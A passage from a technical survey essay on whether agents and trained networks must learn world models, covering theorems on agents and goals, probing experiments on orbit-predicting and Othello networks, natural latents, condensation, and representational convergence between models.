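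Nayebi also proves that even perfect performance on these bets doesn't determine counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted differently. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients. In one world, the same patients respond to both drugs. In another, each drug cures exactly the patients the other would not. A doctor who gives each patient one drug sees the same cure rates in both worlds, so the same choices are best in both. But when a patient recovers on one drug, the other drug would also have worked in the first world and would have failed in the second world. An agent can therefore correctly predict the effects of all its actions and still be unable to tell what would have happened in a past case if it had acted differently. The exception is an environment with no randomness, where the transitions also determine the counterfactuals.

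The two papers use different goals, so they seem to disagree about agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. Cifuentes proves that an observer can still recover the hidden transition probabilities, while Nayebi finds that this is generally impossible without further assumptions. Cifuentes's goals refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd, and that the result fails if goals refer only to what the agent observes.

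Nayebi's goals refer to observations. A correct even-odds bet on rain shows only whether the agent's information puts the chance above or below 50%. An examiner can learn more by asking whether the agent would rather bet on rain or on a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then varying that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error in the estimated chance of rain is at most 5 percentage points. This method recovers what the agent must be able to predict about future observations, which may be much less than the full state of the world.

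### Agents that don't know which environment they are in

The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent is told how its environment has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. The agent knows its goal but has to infer from experience which of several environments it is in. If two environments require different actions at the same place, an agent that is nearly optimal in both must arrive there with a different memory in each.

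They measure this by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two environments give to any set of memory states. It must be at least

1 − 2ε/(ρ γᵀ g),

where ε is the most reward the agent loses compared with the best policy, ρ is the least chance that a good agent reaches the place, g is the cost of a wrong action there, γ is the discount factor and T is the latest arrival time. If ε is 0.05, g is 0.5, ρ is 1 and γᵀ is 0.8, the distance must be at least 0.75.

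This guarantees much less than a world model. A single remembered bit, such as whether the controls are reversed, could be enough to separate two environments. Yamin and colleagues prove that transition probabilities can be recovered from memory only if the memory also contains enough information to predict the values of a set of extra goals. Because each of these goals tests a one-step prediction, that assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

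Their experiment used a corridor that ends in a fork, with the goal at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half of the runs, the researchers swapped the "up" and "down" controls without warning. They tried to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its internal state and its action, and compared these predictions with always guessing the most common next position.

| Agent | Reached the goal | Prediction error from internal state | Error from guessing |
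|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 28% | 28% |
| Last three steps | 88% | 33% | 47% |
| Running memory of states | 75% | 17% | 46% |
| Running memory of states and actions | 78% | 28% | 48% |
| No memory, but told which controls apply | 100% | 0% | 50% |

An agent without memory could have reached the goal half the time by always choosing the same arm, but it often failed to commit to either because its training in the two environments conflicted. On the first visit to the fork, no agent's internal state indicated whether the controls were swapped, since the corridor gives no clue. After an agent with memory had tried an arm and come back, a simple classifier could determine this from its internal state in at least 97% of cases.

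Among the agents with memory, the one that remembered three steps succeeded most often, but its internal state was less useful for predicting transitions than that of the agent with a running memory of states. The gap in success is within the experiment's uncertainty, so the ranking may not be reliable. Still, success rates alone would have been a poor guide to which agent contained the better model. None of these agents was near-optimal, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it.

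### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

The theorems concern agents that act, but much of the evidence about trained networks comes from networks that only predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts the paths of planets has learned Newton's laws or only something like the ellipses that Kepler fitted to orbits.

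They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the next position from a list of earlier ones. On new solar systems, it explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

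To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues developed an *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that the examples alone can't determine how a learner generalizes. If a network has learned that positions, velocities and masses determine everything else about an orbit, it should rely on them when it learns a new task from a few examples.

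The probe has three steps. The researchers make up many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state of the system. They train a separate copy of the network on each one. Then they compare the copies' answers for inputs that they weren't trained on. For tasks with yes-or-no answers and a finite number of states, this gives two scores:

respecting state = chance of the same answer, for two inputs with the same state

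distinguishing state = 1 − chance of the same answer, for two inputs with different states.

Both scores are averages over all the tasks, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that always gave the same answer would get a perfect first score but a bad second one.

Orbits have continuous states, so the researchers compared how similar the network's answers were with how similar they should have been. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. The researchers also trained it to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force for 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. It predicted the force poorly at the other points.

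Finally, they trained the network to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 two-body systems, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions for other systems. They did this for five samples, which they called galaxies. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
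| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas don't include the distance. The data and the search method didn't cause these errors, because a simple method that was given the true states and copied forces from the two most similar examples led to Newton's law every time.

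Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but their table is weaker evidence for this than it appears. All five formulas describe the same trained network, and each sample was a random draw of 1,000 points from one test set, so the network's predictions can't have depended on which sample a point ended up in. The formulas more likely differ because no short formula fits the predictions, so the search returns a different poor fit each time. That still counts against the network having learned Newton's law.

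The researchers also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on five solar systems. They gave the models 450 positions from each system, with the force at ten of those positions. The models had to fill in the other forces without being told that the numbers were forces, and their answers were mostly poor. The test was small, and the models' makers have since replaced them.

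### Othello and a walk along a line

The other experiments used systems with a finite number of states. In the first, a walker on a row of up to five squares moves left, moves right or stays put, and the network receives only the list of moves. In the second, the network receives the moves of a game of Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flipping each other's. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict the next move. The networks' top predictions were legal every time for the walker and more than 99% of the time for Othello, but the networks scored much lower on the probe.

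| Network | Walker, five squares: respecting / distinguishing | Othello: respecting / distinguishing |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 / 0.87 | 0.68 / 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.69 |

Scores were high when the row had only two squares and fell as the row got longer. The transformer did worst on the walker. The other four types of model keep a running summary of the moves so far, which suits a task where each move changes the position by at most one square.

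The researchers suspected that the networks were merging states with the same legal moves. On the row of five squares, the middle three allow the same moves, so a network can predict legal moves without telling them apart. For Othello, the transformer's distinguishing score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, many drawings had discs of the wrong colour but implied exactly the right legal moves. If this explanation is right, the networks have learned an abstraction that keeps everything their original task requires but omits details that other tasks need.

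However, a low distinguishing score doesn't prove that a network fails to represent the board. The probe's tasks label each board at random, so two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as any other pair. A learner that represented the whole board might still reasonably predict similar labels for similar boards, which would lower its score. Boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways, which could explain part of the gap between 0.46 and 0.63. The score for respecting state is better evidence, because a learner that relied only on the board would always give the same answer for the same board.

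The probe also predicts performance on new tasks less well than Vafa and colleagues say. They trained the networks to answer questions about the board, such as whether black or white has more discs. The transformer already trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. Yet the one that started from scratch had the better probe scores for Othello, 0.71 and 0.84. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores did better on such questions, but they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculated from their tables, the correlations with accuracy on the three questions are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with better scores tended to do worse. Training on moves evidently gave the networks useful information about the board that the combined score doesn't measure.

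Earlier studies used a different method to find the board inside Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal Othello moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, could read the contents of each square. The probe was right 98.6% of the time when the categories were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", but only 74.5% of the time when they were "black", "white" and "empty". The lower figure is no better than one could get by knowing where players had placed discs and ignoring all the flips. The network therefore represents the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.

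The network also uses this information. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how researchers changed the network's moves by changing its internal activity along the directions found by the probes. Interchange interventions give similar evidence. A network can contain a nearly complete representation of the board and use it to choose moves, while similar networks don't rely consistently on the board when they learn something new.

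### Kepler or Newton?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of how its designers set it up. Liu's team made three changes.

The first concerned how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network's codes for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones, so it had to learn the layout of space from data. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that the best linear fit from its internal codes to the true coordinates explained only 86% of their variation, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Without a planet's precise position, the network can't work out its distance from the sun, let alone the force.

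Using fewer bins helps. In a simpler task with waves in one dimension, the unexplained share of the variation was roughly

0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Liu and colleagues chose to avoid bins altogether and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

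That created a new problem. When the network used its own predictions as inputs for the next step, small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. The second change added random noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

The network became Newtonian only after the third change, which limited how many past positions it could see. The researchers used linear probes to look in its internal activity for the force on the planet and for the size and shape of the ellipse. The table gives the share of the variation in each quantity that the best probe explained.

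| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler did. Two positions aren't enough to do this directly, but they are enough for Newton's method. If the planet is at x(t) now and was at x(t − h) a moment ago, then

x(t + h) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − h) + h² a(t),

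where a(t) is the acceleration due to the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it, so the network has to calculate the acceleration.

Two positions are enough only because every sun in this experiment had the same mass. In the original data, the suns' masses differed by up to a factor of ten, so the network would have needed at least a third position, because two show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its sun is pulling. The new experiment shows that a network can learn how force depends on distance, but doesn't test whether it can learn how force depends on mass. It also relies on probes, which show that the force is present in the network's activity. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the harder test of training the network on a few forces and checking its predictions for the rest.

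The Keplerian network represented the force less well than the Newtonian network but predicted orbits more accurately over long periods, because a curve fitted to 100 positions is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to work better in situations unlike those in its training data. This is plausible, but they present it as speculation. An ellipse is the right curve only while a planet orbits a single sun undisturbed. If a passing star changed the planet's orbit, the 100 past positions would no longer lie on one ellipse, whereas the equation above would need only one more term for the star's pull.

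### Do the theorems and the experiments conflict?

The theorems seem to imply that success requires a world model, but they don't apply to the orbit network, which succeeded without Newton's laws. It had one task, predicting the next position, and no actions to choose from, so it never had to achieve a goal. The Othello networks learned which moves are legal, but their training didn't reward winning. Even for agents that choose actions to achieve goals, Richens and colleagues require success at goals with many steps, and find that success at one-step goals doesn't guarantee a world model.

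The two sides also mean different things by a world model. Richens and colleagues mean accurate probabilities for the next state. By that standard, the orbit network has an excellent model of undisturbed orbits. Vafa and colleagues looked for masses and forces, which the network never had to predict during its original training. An agent could satisfy the theorem perfectly without representing either.

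Suppose the agent were a spacecraft that had to reach a series of planets. Each time it fired its engine, it would enter a new orbit, so it could no longer rely on continuing one ellipse. To succeed at enough different journeys, it would have to predict the effect of firing the engine at every position and speed. The theorem would guarantee that its choices contained this information to within some error. But the information could be an enormous table instead of Newton's law, and a table for one sun wouldn't help the spacecraft near a heavier one.

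Success therefore supports conclusions only about what the tasks required. Nayebi makes the same point about memory, noting that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent distinguishes two situations if none of its goals depends on the difference. Testing an agent on more tasks of the same kind may reveal very little. A better test is a task that an agent with the suspected shortcut would fail, such as predicting an orbit after a push.

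Performing well in new environments requires more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. Richens and colleagues prove this using two variables, one of which causes the other. In a greenhouse, for example, the temperature of the air determines the reading on the thermometer. An agent that controls the heater and the windows can learn exactly how each action changes the temperature and the reading, and achieve any goal that involves them, without knowing which one causes the other. If someone then holds a lighter under the thermometer, an agent that believes the reading determines the temperature will expect the whole greenhouse to get hotter.

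## When do two agents' abstractions correspond?

Two agents can make the same predictions with different variables. Suppose two psychologists model the same pupils' results on a range of tests. One uses each pupil's verbal ability, V, and mathematical ability, M. The other uses general ability, V + M, and a leaning towards words, V − M. Each pair of numbers determines the other, so the models predict equally well and further testing could not favour either. But no single variable in one model matches a single variable in the other, so it makes no sense to ask which psychologist measures "ability" more accurately. To compare two abstractions one variable at a time, we first need a translation between them.

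The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories could agree about every possible observation and still posit quite different things. Yet people usually understand each other, and a small child can learn a new word from a few examples. The child could not do this if every way of grouping its experiences were an equally likely meaning, so some variables must be much easier to share than others.

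### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of observations but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses. The answer depends on two properties.

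- *Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). The bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one set from the other.
- *Redundancy* means that each observation determines the latent by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it if any one patch is enough to identify the colour.

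A *natural latent* has both properties.

The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant, so Alice can work out R from X₁ alone and Bob can work it out from X₂ alone. Once Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Alice's answer is independent of Bob's. But both answers are always the same, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies. R therefore has just one value for each value of Λ.

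If Alice's latent is natural, any mediator that Bob uses will determine it. The converse is also true. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and anything else, or he could use X₂. Each of these must determine Alice's latent on its own, so her latent must be redundant. The full theorem assumes that both latents mediate and that the agents agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂. Under these assumptions, Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's exactly when hers is also redundant. Without the assumption that Alice's latent mediates, a constant would also meet the guarantee, because any latent determines a constant. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

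Temperature is the standard example. In a sealed box of gas, X₁ and X₂ can be two small, well-separated regions. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their speeds give the temperature to within about 5 parts in a billion, so either region is enough to find it. Collisions scramble nearly everything else, so given the temperature, the details of one region provide almost no information about the other. If Alice's latent is the temperature and Bob's tracks every molecule in one region, Bob's would contain far more information, but he could calculate Alice's from it.

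Temperature meets the conditions only approximately, and so do most useful latents. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure the errors in bits. If mediation fails by at most ε_med and redundancy by at most ε_red, someone who knows the mediator has at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty left about the redundant variable.

In their worked example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. At first she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The other variable is whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, unless the bias is close to one half. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for someone who has seen neither. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has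 at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. The actual figure is about 0.04, so the limit is loose but still useful.

The translation works in only one direction. An agent that knows the bias can nearly always work out the majority, but the majority doesn't determine the bias, since coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time both give a majority of heads.

### Noise, and how the observations are divided

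Many pairs of observations have no exact natural latent. Suppose X₁ is the result of a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time someone replaces the copy with a fresh toss. According to *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), the observations still share 0.955 bits out of 1. But all four combinations of heads and tails are possible, so if Alice and Bob each calculate an answer from their own observation, their answers are certain to match only if they give the same answer for heads as for tails. Such an answer contains no information about the toss. Because even this little noise rules out an exact natural latent, nearly every use of natural latents depends on the approximate version.

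*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) works out how good the approximation can be. Suppose Alice and Bob watch the same room through different cameras. Let R_A be the number of bits about the latent that Alice would gain by also seeing Bob's camera, and R_B the number that Bob would gain from Alice's. Let M be the information that the cameras still share when the latent is known. Then

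R_A + R_B = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + M,

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that two things share. A richer latent leaves less unexplained, but each agent can see less of it.

If the observations are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, each agent cannot recover ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits of the best latent that explains all of their agreement. This loss is 0.29 bits when ρ is 0.5 and 0.46 bits when ρ is 0.9. It approaches half a bit as the observations become nearly identical, then drops to zero when they are exactly identical. Leaving some of the agreement unexplained reduces the loss, but for nearly identical observations, either M or the larger of R_A and R_B is still at least about 0.2 bits.

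The same half bit appears when Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls of one die. Adding Bob's run to Alice's halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, more information about it. Wentworth and Lorell call the bias an approximate natural latent, but this half-bit error doesn't shrink as the runs get longer. Rounding the bias doesn't remove the error either. Carol's two batches share about 3.9 bits. If she records only which tenth of the range the bias is in, her record holds at most 3.3 bits, so at least half a bit of the agreement between the batches goes unexplained. Losing half a bit hardly matters to agents that share hundreds of bits, but it is a large part of the shared information when they have only a single number in common.

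These results use a looser kind of redundancy, in which the latent may include random noise. *Redux: stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that if a latent meets the looser conditions with a small total error, then some function of the observations meets the stricter ones with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Others soon cut the factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value is about 2. With a factor of 96, an error of 0.001 bits under the looser conditions guarantees an error of at most about 0.1 bits under the stricter ones.

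The agents also have to divide their observations in the same way. Suppose they have four temperature readings, from a kitchen and a bedroom on Monday and Tuesday. Dividing the readings by room gives two sets that agree because of the weather on each day, while dividing them by day gives two sets that agree because one room is usually warmer. Agents that divide the readings differently can therefore find different latents in the same data, and the theorem does not connect those latents.

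### Predictions that nearly agree

Real agents rarely make identical predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell found that small differences can make their result fail. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample in which a channel sends a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output will match the input exactly, while Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output will be unrelated to the input. Each still gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

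The KL divergence between their predictions is then only about 50 bits in either direction. Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty, so the latents differ by a million bits. Each latent meets the conditions for its own agent to within about a billionth of a bit, so approximation error doesn't explain the mismatch. Lengthening the message can make the difference between the latents arbitrarily large.

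It is debatable whether Alice and Bob nearly agree in any ordinary sense. After seeing the input, she expects one particular output and he thinks every output is equally likely. Their divergence is small only relative to the length of the message. A measure that counted them as far apart would exclude this case, but Wentworth and Lorell want to keep KL divergence because it connects their theory to thermodynamics. They later found a partial repair that requires both agents to construct their latents by a particular recipe. The agents then roughly agree on what each value of a latent would imply about the observations, but still disagree on which values are likely. The limit on the remaining error grows with the number of variables, so the repair works best with few variables.

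### Condensation

A natural latent is one variable that all the observations share, but most concepts apply to only some of what an agent observes. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, deals with many overlapping concepts. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an information desk. The clerks keep their information in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimize the total length of the fetched notebooks for every set of questions.

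*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin toss decides the topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each chosen at random from two on that topic (cat and dog, or hammer and saw). There are 4 bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to read to answer different questions.

| How the information is stored | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three words |
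|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One notebook for each whole word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic tagged with all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Putting everything in one notebook compresses it perfectly, but a clerk has to read all of it to answer a question about one word. With a separate notebook for each word, the clerk rereads the topic with every word. Only the arrangement with the topic tagged for all three words requires the least reading possible for every question.

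In the probabilistic version of the theory, each notebook is a latent Y_B, where B is the set of observations it helps to reconstruct. For a set of questions A, the cost is

score(A) = Σ H(Y_B | all Y_C with C larger than B and containing it),

summing over every B that overlaps A. H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a variable. The score is never lower than H(X_A), the entropy of the answers themselves, and a condensation is *perfect* if it equals H(X_A) for every A.

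A perfect score requires something like redundancy and mediation. Answering a question about word 1 must take no more information than word 1 contains, so every latent tagged with word 1 must be recoverable from that word alone. When a question is about two words, the information they share must be counted only once, so the shared latents must account for all of it.

Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables correspond, and *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) describes the result. For any set of tags, the group of latents whose tags include that set in one condensation determines the corresponding group in the other. Individual latents need not determine each other. For example, one agent could record each word as 0 for cat or hammer and 1 for dog or saw, while another uses 0 for cat or saw and 1 for dog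 or hammer. Neither agent's record of the first word determines the other's on its own, but it does when combined with the topic (animals or tools).

Gillen and Chiang also show that natural latents are a special case of condensation. You can turn an approximate natural latent into an approximate condensation by tagging it with every observation and storing the rest of each observation separately. Condensation therefore covers more situations, but it guarantees only that groups of latents match, while two natural latents match one to one.

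### When the match is only approximate

Eisenstat's general theorem covers imperfect condensations, but its limit on the mismatch is useful only under further conditions. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) gives three. First, no observation can depend on too many latents. Second, an agent must be able to recover each latent from any large enough part of the observations that latent affects. Third, different groups of latents may depend on each other only through the latents they share. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that a nearly perfect score implies the second and third conditions.

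How well two agents' latents match then depends on how distinct each agent's latents are from one another. If no two latents in either condensation affect nearly the same observations, Eisenstat expects each latent to have one counterpart. Otherwise, each latent is determined by a small group of the other agent's latents. He writes that such results can be proved, but that the definition has no settled reference yet and needs less artificial examples.

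Eisenstat's example of a match between one variable and a few others is a random walk. A particle takes 100 steps, each one place left or right at random, and two agents summarise its path. One records the particle's position after 50 steps, and the other records it after 40 and after 70. Neither of the second agent's records is equivalent to the first agent's, but together they give the position after 50 steps to within about 2.6 places, compared with 7.1 for someone who knows only where the walk began. Trees and their branches are similarly hard to match one to one in descriptions of a landscape, because knowing about a branch contributes to an agent's knowledge of the tree.

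Good condensations don't always exist. Suppose a hall light has a switch at each end and is on exactly when the switches are in different positions, with both positions random. Any two of the three facts (the two switches and the light) determine the third, so all three together contain 2 bits. But no two of them share any information, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. With three separate notebooks, answering a question about everything takes 3 bits. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that the rule about fetching every tagged notebook is hard to justify except by the results it makes possible.

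Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting features from language models' internal activity. The ranking depended on the data. A sparse autoencoder, which extracts features that are usually inactive, did best on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions with the most variation, did best when the shared concept was a choice between 50 words. Kirchner points out that these comparisons don't test whether two good condensations agree, and suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their features.

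### Do trained networks converge?

The theorem applies to agents that meet certain conditions, and Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that many real minds meet them. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that can pass only a little information from its senses to its predictions should tend to use the latent. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that has to cope with missing inputs should tend to track it.

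Machine-learning researchers have proved related results about particular kinds of model. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) considers models that give the same probabilities to observations in every class of data, and finds that they must share hidden concepts if the classes are varied enough. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) assumes that hidden concepts generate text. If the text is diverse enough, a language model's internal representation is approximately

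A · log p(concepts | text),

where A is a matrix. Two such models would be related by roughly a linear map, provided that neither matrix discards information. Both results start by assuming that there are true concepts to recover, which is part of what is in dispute.

The best-known empirical claim is the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024. They argued that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. To test this, they took about 1,000 captioned pictures and found, for each one, the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then calculated what fraction of the ten matched. Better language models matched the vision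 models more closely, but the highest score was about 0.16, far above the 0.01 expected by chance and far below a perfect match of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference is noise or a real disagreement between the representations.

Rishi Jha and colleagues found stronger agreement among text models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. They trained a method to translate one model's embeddings into another's without using any text embedded by both. In the best cases, the translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the true embeddings (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction), and the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings without a mistake. But these models had all learned from similar human writing, so their agreement could come from the writing as much as from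 the world.

Two papers from 2026 weaken the case for general convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. When they corrected for this by measuring how high the scores go when the pairs are shuffled, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were.

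In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Sophia Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and text with up to millions of items instead of about 1,000, and agreement fell substantially. A larger collection makes the test harder. If ten of 1,000 pictures show dogs, two models can agree on a dog's neighbours just by recognising dogs. With thousands of dogs, they also have to agree on which dogs are most alike. Koepke and colleagues concluded that most of the remaining agreement concerned broad categories, and the trend towards better agreement did not appear to continue in newer language models.

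The evidence supports convergence on coarse groupings much better than convergence on a complete model of the world. It also concerns similarity between whole representations. Two networks could agree on which pictures are alike without sharing any single variable, just as the two psychologists would agree on which pupils are alike.

### Different needs and different data

The main argument against convergence is that which abstractions are useful to an agent depends on what it needs and what it can observe. A cook groups tomatoes with onions, and a botanist groups them with grapes. Bees can see ultraviolet patterns on petals that look plain to people. The Othello networks described earlier seem to have merged boards that allowed the same moves, because their training never required them to tell those boards apart.

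Supporters of convergence can reply that their claim is about minds in similar environments. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same observations, which a bee and a person do not. Huh and colleagues also accept that pictures and text can each contain information the other lacks. The cook and the botanist have different needs, but they can easily learn each other's categories. Natural latents depend only on the probabilities of the observations, so an agent's needs could affect which latents it tracks without affecting which ones exist.

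This reply is sound, but it replaces the claim that agents already have the same abstractions with the much narrower claim that they could learn each other's where their observations overlap. Needs have an even larger role in condensation, because Demski interprets the variables to be condensed as questions that matter to the agent. Two agents with different lists of questions are condensing different things, so Eisenstat's theorem gives no reason to expect their latents to match.

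### When a new theory replaces an old one

Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents can help scientists choose concepts that will survive in later theories, the way much of Newton's account of gravity survives in general relativity. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new one explains everything that connects them, then the new theory's latents must determine any natural latent of the old one. But this theorem requires the two theories to make the same predictions, and scientists usually replace a theory because it predicts something wrongly. For example, Newton's theory gets the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit wrong by 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree. The theorem has no general guarantee even for differences that small.

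Another objection is that an old theory may not be a smooth limit of the new one. The physicist Michael Berry and the philosopher Robert Batterman have studied many such cases. For example, suppose two beams of light, each of brightness 1, meet on a screen at a slight angle. If light travels in rays, the brightness is 2 everywhere. If light is a wave, the beams form stripes, and the brightness varies between 0 and 4. Halving the wavelength makes the stripes half as wide, but the brightness still varies between 0 and 4, so the brightness at a given point doesn't converge to 2 as the wavelength shrinks.

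The brightness averaged over many stripes is 2 at every wavelength, so the ray theory's brightness corresponds in the wave theory only to an average over an area. Translating it as the brightness at a point would be wrong almost everywhere on the screen. A discontinuous limit doesn't prevent translation, but two agents may have to agree on how coarsely to observe the world before their abstractions correspond.

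## What should an agent do when its model stops fitting?

An agent whose model stops fitting has to notice the failure, find a better model, and work out what its goals mean in the new model's terms. The last step resembles translating between two agents' abstractions, except that here one agent holds both abstractions.

The Canadian cod fishery shows how much can depend on noticing. As Kummerfeld and Danks (2013), in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference*, describe, fishery scientists couldn't count the cod, so they estimated the stock from how much fishermen caught for a given effort. They assumed that

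catch per unit of effort = q × stock,

with q fixed. This worked well from 1962 to 1974. Then boats got better technology, crews learned the area, and the shrinking stock gathered in dense pockets. Each of these made cod easier to catch, so q rose and the model overestimated the stock. The scientists still used it to set catch limits in the 1980s, and the fishery collapsed in 1992. By 2013 less than 1% of the original population was left.

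Kummerfeld and Danks use the term *context-driven model change* for cases where something the model leaves out changes, and the relation the model describes changes with it.

### When a goal comes apart

Stuart Armstrong's talk *“Generalised” models*, which is about extending moral categories to new situations, describes a model as a triple (F, E, Q). This description includes the goals people state in the model.

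- F is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas.
- E is a set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which someone intends the model to hold.
- Q is a probability distribution that gives the probability of some features given others. For a gas, Q could express the ideal gas law.

A second model (F\*, E\*, Q\*) *refines* the first if it covers everything the first covers and predicts at least as well there. More exactly, a map q takes some or all of the new environments to old ones, and every old environment has at least one new counterpart. To compare predictions, we set Q(A | B) beside

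Q\*( q⁻¹(A) | q⁻¹(B) ),

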